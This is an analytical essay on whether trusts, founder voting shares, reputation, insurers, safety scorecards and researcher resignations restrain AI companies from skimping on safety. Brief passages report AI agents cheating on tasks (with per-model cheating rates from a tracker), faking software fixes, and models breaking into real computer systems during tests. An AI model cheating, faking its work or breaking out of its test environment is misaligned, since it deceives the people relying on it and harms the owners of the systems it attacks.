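| Seats | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust |
| 3 | Other shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal |

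The Trust therefore chooses a majority of the board only if the nominating committee agrees. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control that committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, is to sit on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Before the listing, the Trust had four of the board's seven seats to fill, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which does not mention needing a committee's consent. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of those four seats, and the fourth had been empty since May. The Amodeis and an investor, Yasmin Razavi, held the other three.

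The founders' 50.1% comes from another special share, Class F, which belongs to a company the seven of them own together. They had no extra voting power before Anthropic prepared to list, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own about 10% of Anthropic's stock, a stake that will fall to about 2% if they keep their giving pledge.

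If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so a new majority of shareholders would need longer to replace them.

### Who can end the Trust

Morley and colleagues described a "failsafe" that has always let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the Trust may not protect anything if shareholders can abolish it whenever it stands in their way.

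How easily shareholders can override the Trust depends on details that Anthropic had not published when loops examined its corporate structure in October. loops found no override mechanism in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that, if one exists, it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The founders' new share makes it less likely that investors could change the Trust alone. Outside shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot reach the required majority without the founders if the founders' votes count toward it. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that employees receive a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters, some of which concern protections built into the structure. OpenAI's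 staff had no formal vote in 2023 and had to threaten to leave, but Anthropic employees who side with the founders against the Trust may be able to win without such a threat.

### If the Trust and the founders disagree over a release

Suppose that a new model is worth $20 billion to Anthropic's owners but adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost everyone else $99 trillion. The expected harm to others is $99 billion. A director will favor the release if they give other people's losses less than about 20% of the weight they give the owners' gains. Suppose the three directors whom the founders help elect give those losses a weight of 10%, and the Trust's three give them a weight of 50%.

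The board might never vote on such a release. Anthropic's executives run the company, and the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board in such a case. The Trust gets advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but may not get it for an ordinary product launch.

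If the board does vote, three directors oppose the release, three support it and the seventh decides. The seventh would block the release at a weight of 30% and allow it at 15%. The founders can influence the outcome in advance by refusing to consent to anyone too cautious, or they could leave the seat empty, which would produce a tie. Under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

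The Trust's own three directors might also side with the founders. The trustees could then replace them, but they couldn't remove the seventh director without the nominating committee's consent. Gadinis likewise told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

If the seventh director sides with the Trust, the board can order the company to hold the model back, and can replace the chief executive if he refuses. The founders could then try to overrule the Trust with the employees' help, or threaten to leave and take staff with them. So the Trust wins a serious dispute only if the seventh director sides with it and the staff don't back the founders.

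A split among the founders could make the outcome less cautious. If three founders wanted to replace a director who had favored a risky release, three wanted to keep that director and one abstained, the Class F share would follow the public's vote. The decision would then rest with public shareholders, who mostly bought the stock to make money.

The Trust gains power as the founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough of them have gone. Selfish successors with no special share would then face a board on which the Trust chose at least three of the seven directors, and probably four. Founders who trusted themselves but not their successors would want this arrangement. It gives the public much less protection against the founders' own mistakes, and Anthropic may build its most dangerous models while they are still in charge.

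OpenAI's committee has more formal power, because it can block a release without winning a board vote. Its weakness is that Altman selected the current board, according to Fried, and that most of the people who supervise the business also help run it.

### Whether mission guardians backfire

Critics usually say that mission guardians, the people inside a company who can override investors to protect its mission, do too little. Nothing rewards them for protecting the mission, and founders, investors and staff with shares push them toward profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, hurting investors and setting back their own cause. Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians could override investors and had a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's.

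When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-seat board on which nine directors would choose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and the independent directors looked after the brand and its social mission. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. Then in July 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company selling their ice cream in Israel, because it also sold in the territories Israel controls.

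Customers boycotted the brand in response, several American states sold their Unilever holdings, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. In 2022 Unilever let the Israeli company keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in those territories. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where investors nearly lost everything, Altman stayed, and leading researchers they describe as safety-minded left to start competing companies.

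The paper argues that Anthropic avoids this risk because shareholders can dismiss its trustees, so the trustees will avoid fights they expect to lose. It concedes that this also makes them more likely to do too little. The paper came out in May 2026, before the founders received their special share. If investors now need the founders' votes to dismiss the trustees, the trustees have less reason to fear investors and more reason to fear the founders.

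Only two of the three companies had guardians whom investors could not dismiss. Both arrangements broke down, but two cases are too few to support a general rule. Even if each arrangement had only a 22% chance of breaking down, both would do so about one time in twenty. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also lasted 21 years before it broke down. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory whose loss would have devastated the local economy. Disputes that guardians settle quietly attract less attention than a public disaster, which makes guardians look worse than they are.

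The damage at Ben & Jerry's is also hard to measure. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the week after the announcement, but the company also warned that week that rising costs would squeeze its profits. The drop over six months partly reflected investors' hostile reaction to its failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. The boycotts surely cost Unilever something, but the full $20 billion is not a fair estimate of what the directors cost its investors.

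The directors also did not clearly achieve the opposite of what they wanted, because the ice cream was already on sale in the territories and would have stayed on sale if they had done nothing. They did lose the chance to stop those sales later by refusing to renew the license. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which concerned causes such as sustainable farming and charity. On that reading, Ben & Jerry's is more a warning about vague mandates than about guardians who take their mission seriously, and Anthropic's purpose of benefiting humanity is even vaguer.

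*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) puts the blame on the other side, arguing that the arrangement exposed Ben & Jerry's mission to a parent company that nobody could restrain. Fried was himself an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts that he and Reiter discuss. The two accounts disagree about who behaved badly, but in both, the guardians had formal rights that they could not enforce against the people who ran the business.

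### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled many European companies for decades. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes. Carlsberg's foundation has about 30% of the brewery's shares and roughly three-quarters of the votes. Research on such companies is mostly encouraging. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-controlled Danish companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others.

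Fried and Reiter set Novo Nordisk aside because its foundation's mission fits well with investors' interests. The foundation funds science and health, and it has more to give when the company makes more. That distinction is sound, and it limits what AI companies can learn from Danish ones. The Danish companies show that a nonprofit can control a large business for generations without ruining it, but not that the nonprofit will give up profit to protect strangers.

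Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, similarly found that among more than a hundred Danish companies controlled by foundations, businesses performed better when the foundation's board kept more distance from management. They argued that distance makes a foundation's directors think like outside owners, who judge a company by its profits. By that standard, OpenAI's overlapping boards are a poor design even for making money. But more distance might also make the Foundation's directors focus more on profit, when the attorneys general want them to focus on safety.

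Foundations sometimes use their power. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would step down after a dispute with the foundation. The company had lost ground in the American market for obesity drugs, and the foundation wanted faster change. The foundation's chair took over as chair of the company. The dispute was about commercial performance, but the foundation replaced the people in charge and kept the company intact, which OpenAI's nonprofit had failed to do.

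One likely reason is that Novo Nordisk's value lies largely in patents and factories, which employees cannot take with them. In 2023, much of OpenAI's value was in people who could start work at Microsoft within days. Legal control gives guardians less power when a company depends heavily on staff who can leave together. If AI companies come to depend more on their data centers and less on particular researchers, employees will find it harder to overrule a board by leaving or threatening to leave.

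## Reputation with customers, insurers and the public

A careless company can lose customers no matter who controls its board. Reputation could therefore restrain even owners who care only about themselves, without a binding trust or a founder's leadership. But customers have to notice the carelessness and mind it enough to leave.

### When a selfish seller keeps its promises

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller who cares only about profit will keep a promise that no court can enforce. In their model, buyers can't judge a product's quality before they pay for it, so a seller can promise high quality, deliver something cheaper to make, and keep the difference. By the next period every customer has learned of the deception, and none of them ever trusts that seller again.

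Let H be the profit an honest seller earns each year, beyond what its money and skills would earn elsewhere. Let C be the profit from one year of cheating, and r the interest rate. Honest profits go on forever and are worth H/r today, while the cheat's single year is worth C/(1 + r). A selfish seller stays honest as long as

C / (1 + r) < H / r

At an interest rate of 5%, cheating is profitable only if it brings in more than 21 times an honest year's profit, which few frauds do.

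If competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, H is zero and the seller always cheats, however quickly customers find out. Customers therefore have to pay more than the competitive price to give the seller something to lose. Spending that the seller can't recover, such as on a brand, also reassures customers, because the seller forfeits it by cheating. A frontier company that cheated would forfeit its brand, but it could still lease out its data centers. By this logic, a price war between AI companies would weaken their reasons to be careful even if nobody's values changed.

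### Why catastrophe fits the model badly

Customers in the model discover poor quality as soon as they use the product, but when an AI company skips a safety test, usually nothing happens. Suppose a selfish company can save $1 billion by skipping a test, and its future profits from loyal customers are worth $500 billion. If skipping the test adds a 1% chance of an accident that drives every customer away, the expected loss is $5 billion, so the company runs the test. If it adds only a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is $500 million, so the company skips it. If the accident would also cost the public $10 trillion, that decision saves the company $1 billion and imposes an expected cost of $10 billion on everyone else.

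Reputation matters only if the company has future sales to lose. After a true catastrophe there may be no customers left, and even a lesser one can't cost the company more than it is worth. Some founders may also believe that the first very powerful model will soon end ordinary competition for customers, which would give them less reason to care what buyers will think of them in ten years. For a company that expects only three more years of ordinary sales, cheating pays once it brings in about three times an honest year's profit, instead of 21 times.

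The seller in the model cheats its own customers, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no dealings with the company. Some customers might still leave in disgust, and stock prices can be used to estimate how much that usually costs a company.

### Harming customers costs more than harming strangers

Economists measure reputational penalties with event studies. They estimate how much market value a company lost after bad news, allowing for movements in the whole market, and subtract fines, damages and repair costs. The remainder is the reputational penalty, which is the amount investors expect the company to lose because customers, lenders and suppliers trust it less.

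*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases of financial misreporting that US authorities brought against companies from 1978 to 2002. It subtracted the part of each fall in share price that merely corrected an inflated price. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) did similar work on companies that broke environmental laws. Its sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova.

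| | Financial misreporting | Environmental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in share value | 38% | 1.69% on first reports of an allegation |
| Legal costs | 8.8% of the fall | More than the whole fall, in cases with known penalties |
| Reputational penalty | 66.6% of the fall | About 20.5% of the fall, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The pollution figures come from different subsets of cases, so they don't sum to the total. In the fraud cases, the remaining quarter of the fall corrected the inflated price. For every dollar a company had added to its value by exaggeration, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents to legal penalties and $2.71 to reputational damage.

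The two kinds of misconduct have different victims. Deceived investors and lenders will demand better terms or take their money elsewhere, and customers may wonder what else the company is hiding. People who live downstream of a factory usually don't do business with it, so they have no business to withdraw. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* (Jones and Rubin, 2001) examined a wider range of environmental incidents and found no significant market response overall. It concluded that the market punishes companies only for harming customers or suppliers.

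The absence of a large reputational penalty in pollution cases also helps to answer an objection to the fraud study. A reputational penalty is whatever is left after subtracting everything else, so it could simply reflect errors in the method. But those errors should also leave a large remainder in pollution cases.

Investors and the public may have grown less tolerant of pollution since 2000, when social media did not exist and few funds screened companies for their environmental record. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the pollution study with newer data to test for this change. Share prices fell by less than in the earlier study, and the reputational penalties were still insignificant on average.

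If a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its listing, lost the same proportion of its value as the average company in the fraud study, about $380 billion of the loss would be reputational. The equivalent figure for the average pollution case is about $5 billion, even taking the uncertain 20.5% at face value. These figures are crude, since few of the companies in either study were nearly that large and hardly any of the pollution cases were disasters. But they suggest that reputation gives an AI company a strong reason to protect its customers' data and software, while adding little to its legal reasons for protecting strangers.

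The comparison with pollution might not fully apply to AI. A factory that poisons a river can still make excellent paint, but a model that escapes its test environment and attacks a stranger's computers might do the same inside a customer's network. Buyers would therefore learn something about the product from the harm to someone else. This gives companies a commercial reason to prevent models from acting against their users' wishes. They have less commercial reason to prevent misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist may be doing exactly what its user asked, and other buyers may not see that as a defect.

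### One company's accident can hurt them all

Klein and Leffler noted that if buyers can't tell which company made a product, one producer's poor quality reduces sales for the whole industry. The same happens when the public can't tell careful companies from careless ones. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, an executive at the rival oil company Amoco complained that the company would "have to live with the sins of our brothers", according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*.

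Barnett and King measured this effect in the chemical industry. They tracked the share prices of other chemical companies for five days after each accident, collecting more than 30,000 observations. Before December 1984, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. That month, a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. For the next five years, the average accident cost other companies about 1.1%, nearly as much as the 1.4% that a typical accident cost the company where it happened.

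When the public blames all AI companies for one company's accident, each company has less reason to be careful. Suppose one company's carelessness causes an accident that destroys $200 billion of the combined value of four AI companies. The careless company loses $50 billion if the public blames all four equally, but the whole $200 billion if the public blames it alone, in which case its rivals may even gain customers. However, shared blame also gives each company a $50 billion stake in the others' safety.

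American nuclear operators acted on such a stake. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody directly, but shares in electric utilities fell, and by 2008 regulators had still not approved a new plant in the United States. Within nine months of the accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its founding chairman said that each licensed operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". Rees regarded this self-regulation as a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the change.

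The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO sent about twenty inspectors to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Many worked for other operators, but never for the one being inspected. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and another week or two on the report, and graded the site from 1 to 5.

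Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every site's grade. Any executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the site down, which had last happened in the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public but told the federal regulator about serious problems.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety INPO caused, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The commission thought government oversight was essential even where an industry policed itself well. It gave the example of large investment banks, which began assessing their own risks under a voluntary federal program in 2004. The program's regulator called it "fundamentally flawed" after several of the banks failed or nearly failed in 2008.

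There are only a few frontier AI companies, but their differences from the nuclear operators make an AI version of INPO less likely. Most electric utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so an operator that admitted a problem to its peers did not lose customers to them. AI companies compete for the same buyers and keep their methods secret from one another. The nuclear operators were also warned by an accident that everyone survived. If the first serious AI accident is a catastrophe, it will come too late to prompt this kind of cooperation.

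A weaker program can repair an industry's reputation without making it safer. After Bhopal, American chemical companies adopted a set of safety commitments called Responsible Care. Barnett and King found that afterward, an accident at one company had a negligible effect on the others' share prices. But companies that joined were no better protected than those that stayed out, so every company had a reason to leave the effort to others. Barnett and King also noted that earlier researchers had found no evidence that several such programs reduced their members' harmful practices. The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably and credited peer pressure among its executives. Still, steadier share prices are poor evidence that plants became safer. An AI industry body that published principles but sent no inspectors could similarly reassure investors and leave its members with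 less reason to improve.

### How far insurers can price safety

Insurers, unlike most customers, can demand to see how a company works and charge it more for carelessness before anything goes wrong. Nuclear insurers inspect plants themselves, and a plant's INPO rating affects its premiums, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. An operator with a poor rating therefore pays higher premiums every year, even if it never has an accident.

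An insurer cares only about losses that it would have to cover. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, nor "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Trout estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most roughly $20 billion.

Suppose a $1 billion precaution lowers the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Society's expected loss falls by $100 billion, but the expected payout on a $20 billion insurance policy falls by only $20 million. An insurer could afford to offer a discount of at most $20 million, so a selfish company would not take the precaution to get the discount.

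Insurance probably does more to prevent accidents that cost less than the policy limit, such as a faulty agent deleting customers' records. Precautions against these may also reduce the risk of something worse, for instance if the same monitoring catches both. But a company that wanted cheaper insurance would start with the precautions that prevent the most claims, and those may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

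### What business customers want from a safe model

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and presents safety as a reason to buy from it. A bank has good reasons to want a model that protects its customers' data, resists hackers and does not invent figures. But it may not be willing to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgment of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the top 100 companies, nearly all of which use AI in their business or products, 32 acknowledged none of them.

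| Risk | Companies in the top 100 that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 |
| Fraud and scams | 29 |
| Loss of privacy | 26 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4 |
| AI misalignment | 2 |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0 |

Only two of the 100 companies acknowledged misalignment, defined here as AI systems acting against human goals or values, and both were among the 13 that develop general-purpose models themselves. Across all the risks, there was no sign that companies were more likely to acknowledge those that experts considered most severe.

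Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it, but no more likely if experts thought the companies were responsible for addressing it. This resembles the difference between the fraud and pollution studies, since companies pay attention to harm that may affect them. If buyers choose models in the same way, an AI company can win business by preventing discrimination or data leaks, but not by spending more to reduce dangers to everyone.

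Public documents are an imperfect guide to what buyers care about. A company may question its suppliers closely in private and publish nothing, or copy a list of risks into its annual report and then ignore them. The study also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample in December 2025.

Anthropic has since disclosed far more than any company in the table. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, pointed out that Anthropic's prospectus covers catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents, but only as possible costs to the company. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors, so it reveals little about how much the company cares about these harms. Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". Customers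 can react to a danger only if they know about it, and a company that expects to lose money in court because of its warnings has a reason to tell them less.

There is little public evidence on whether users or business buyers switched suppliers after safety news in 2025 and 2026. A drop in sales would be hard to interpret, because frequent new models give customers other reasons to switch. One prominent customer, the federal government, left a supplier for being too strict about safety. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to permit their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation and lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contract protections.

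The government is an unusual customer because it can pressure a supplier in ways no bank could. But ordinary buyers may also dislike safeguards that get in their way. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses will sometimes refuse a legitimate vaccine researcher, who can see the inconvenience but not the attack the safeguard might have prevented. When safety and usefulness conflict like this, customers can push a company toward taking more risk.

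A reputation for safety also brings closer scrutiny. Newspapers are more likely to report an oil spill when the company responsible has a good record of social responsibility, and their coverage is no more favorable. An AI company that advertises its caution can therefore expect more attention after an accident than a rival that made no such claims. This gives it more reason to prevent accidents that people would notice, and perhaps also to keep quiet about near misses.

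### Public safety scorecards

Scorecards could help buyers recognize a careless company before an accident. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control.

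Gray Swan, a security startup, tests the models themselves. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in early December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Because two models from one company can differ this much, a buyer who relied on the company's general reputation could easily be misled.

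Buyers have more reason to use the tracker than the index. A business that pays an agent to fix its software loses money if the agent fakes the fix. A low grade on the index for controlling superhuman AI describes a danger to everybody that one customer can't avoid by choosing a different supplier. But a company could do very well on the tracker and still sell a model that helps people make weapons.

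The tracker is too new to have affected sales, and there is no good evidence that the index has affected them. Anthropic's value has risen enormously since the company received the best grade, but the quality of its products could explain the rise just as well.

Disclosure has changed what companies do in other fields. When Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But the law required every company to report the same thing in its annual report, whereas AI companies can ignore a bad grade from a nonprofit. INPO's grades for nuclear plants are not public, but insurers charge plants more for bad grades, and other chief executives demand an explanation.

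## Researchers' norms and the market for AI talent

Researchers who would have run a safety test know at once when an AI company skips it, while customers rarely find out. These researchers are also hard to replace. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. People in such demand can ask an employer for things besides money, including greater care to keep its models from hurting people.

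Economists count a worker's approval of an employer as part of the pay. Some researchers won't join a careless AI company at any salary, but others will if it pays them more. Suppose the going rate is $1 million a year, and a researcher would accept $900,000 from a careful company but want $1.1 million from a careless one. Carelessness then costs a company $200,000 a year for each such researcher, so even a selfish owner will pay for some caution.

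### Experiments with ordinary workers

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) measured how much pay people give up for an employer they think well of. She first posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do tiny online tasks, and got 434 usable participants. Most read about the company's gifts to charity, and a control group did not. Everyone then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job. She had a computer draw the payment at random and hired only those who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody gained by exaggerating.

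The control group asked for 15.8 cents on average, and workers who received the message asked for 14.0 cents, or 11% less, though a difference of that size could still be chance. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message reduced that gap by about 6 cents.

In Burbano's second experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers, and received 79 bids. Applicants who read that the company wanted to help the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the rest. A few very high bids explain part of this gap. When she left out the top and bottom 2% and allowed for differences between the workers, it fell to $33. The message also promised customers excellent service, which may have influenced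 some bidders.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List founded a company and advertised data-entry work in 12 American cities. They emailed details to more than 1,100 people who replied. The email offered $11 or $15 an hour, and half the versions added four sentences saying that the company charged charitable clients only what the work cost. Each person received a version at random. The higher wage raised applications by about 32%, and the four sentences raised them by about 24%. People who applied after reading about the charitable clients also worked faster and more accurately, which lowered the cost of each unit of work by about a quarter.

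### From data entry to frontier AI

These workers responded to what an employer said about itself, which cost the employer almost nothing to say. A company could get the same benefit by talking about safety without spending more on it. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses the AI industry of doing this, arguing that OpenAI's nonprofit structure once attracted a lot of talent and that Anthropic now attracts people the same way while lobbying against regulation. But a researcher who works at a company for years can compare its words with its conduct far better than a freelancer with a one-minute job. A false promise may therefore help a company hire people who later leave.

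On Mechanical Turk, workers who took the charity program as a sign that the company would treat them well asked for less money. Those who said it made them feel good, or gave them a way to donate, did not ask for significantly less. If that pattern holds for AI researchers, a company that is generous to its staff but reckless toward strangers would not have to pay researchers much more because of its recklessness. However, the workers' answers show only a correlation, and researchers who think AI might kill everyone have stronger reasons to care about an employer's conduct than people labeling pictures do.

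A good cause can make people less careful. Hedblom and colleagues mention an experiment by List and Momeni in which messages about social responsibility led some employees to misbehave at work. Researchers who are sure they work for the responsible company might likewise excuse a shortcut they would condemn at a rival.

Even if AI researchers responded as strongly as these workers, their wage demands would hardly affect a company with a trillion dollars at stake. Suppose it employs 2,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and they would accept 11% less if it spent as much on safety as society would want. Spending less than that would add $220 million a year to its payroll. The selfish company in the earlier invented example saves $9.2 billion by underspending on safety, so the higher wages would offset about 2 cents of every dollar saved. With the 44% figure from Elance, they would still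 offset less than 10 cents.

Resignations can cost far more, because they can slow the company down. Revenue figures in Dina (2026), *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, imply that Anthropic had sales of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. At that rate of growth, a company that size loses about $2 billion in sales every quarter if it is a month behind. The earlier example assumed that staff could cost the company 50 cents for each dollar it withheld from safety. Departures that put a company a month behind for most of a year might cost it that much, though it would lose less in profit than in sales.

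Retention figures suggest that a company's mission may help it keep staff, but they don't separate the effect of mission from other causes. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's shares were rising fast, which would encourage staff to stay at any company. DeepMind's rate was almost as high, although it belongs to a large advertising business.

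### What AI researchers believe

Concern about catastrophe is common among AI researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no ties to a company. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

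People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its dangers. About 15% of the researchers the same project invited in 2023 answered, so even a modest difference in willingness could shift the results. But the true share of worried researchers would be small only if worry were much more common among those who answered than among those who didn't.

Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't settle what a researcher owes the public. Many researchers seem to apply to their own jobs the argument that founders make for their companies, that somebody else would do the work anyway. The argument is stronger for one employee among thousands than for a company. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped in a race. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic soon after Benton,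 told *Time* that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among people who do their own part as safely as they can.

### Exit and voice

Someone who dislikes what an organization is doing can leave it or stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. People who stay can explain the problem, but managers find them easier to ignore unless they might leave too.

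Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained the loudest. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad after trucks began to compete with it because its most demanding customers switched and the state covered the losses. He argued that loyalty can keep such people around long enough to be heard.

He also saw that nobody can fully exit from a public harm. A researcher who quits an AI company still lives in the world its models may endanger, and so has a reason to keep objecting from outside, as many former employees have done since 2024.

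### What the resignations changed

Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI working on how to control superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's supply at the time. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team and, within two weeks of Leike's departure, announced a Safety and Security Committee. The committee can now halt a release, though Altman was at first a member.

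Another departure that spring had a clearer effect. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April and refused to sign a promise never to criticize it, even though he risked losing about $1.7 million in shares he had already earned. After the news site Vox reported on these terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from their promises. Anthropic also began to remove such promises from its standard agreements, according to a company statement in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*. The company said its own employees had never risked losing their earned shares by criticizing it.

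These changes made it easier for employees to resign publicly. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" and constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and said he would study poetry. He didn't ask for any particular change, and no policy change has been publicly tied to his letter. In the same month, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety framework that had applied regardless of what rivals did.

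Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned that week over advertising in ChatGPT, but her departure didn't stop the rollout. She argued in *The New York Times* that users had confided in the chatbot more than in anything before it, and that ad revenue would tempt OpenAI to break its own rules. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig doubted that those promises would last.

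Coxon's resignation in September reached far more people. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan reported. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

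Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that competitive pressure would make companies cut corners. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, and Anthropic had still issued no corporate response when The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon's resignation gave two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, an occasion to agree publicly with much of what he said while keeping their jobs.

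Both companies had paused some tests before Coxon resigned, after their models broke into real computer systems that summer, so the pauses can't be credited to him. Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in the same month, but the break-ins had already given him a reason to. The most direct response came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

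David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works when the errors can be so serious. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company responded that it was tightening security in its research systems, monitoring its models more closely and working more with outside testers, which it had described as already under way. OpenAI also canceled a model launch that week, but the reason was that the model had failed the company's safety tests.

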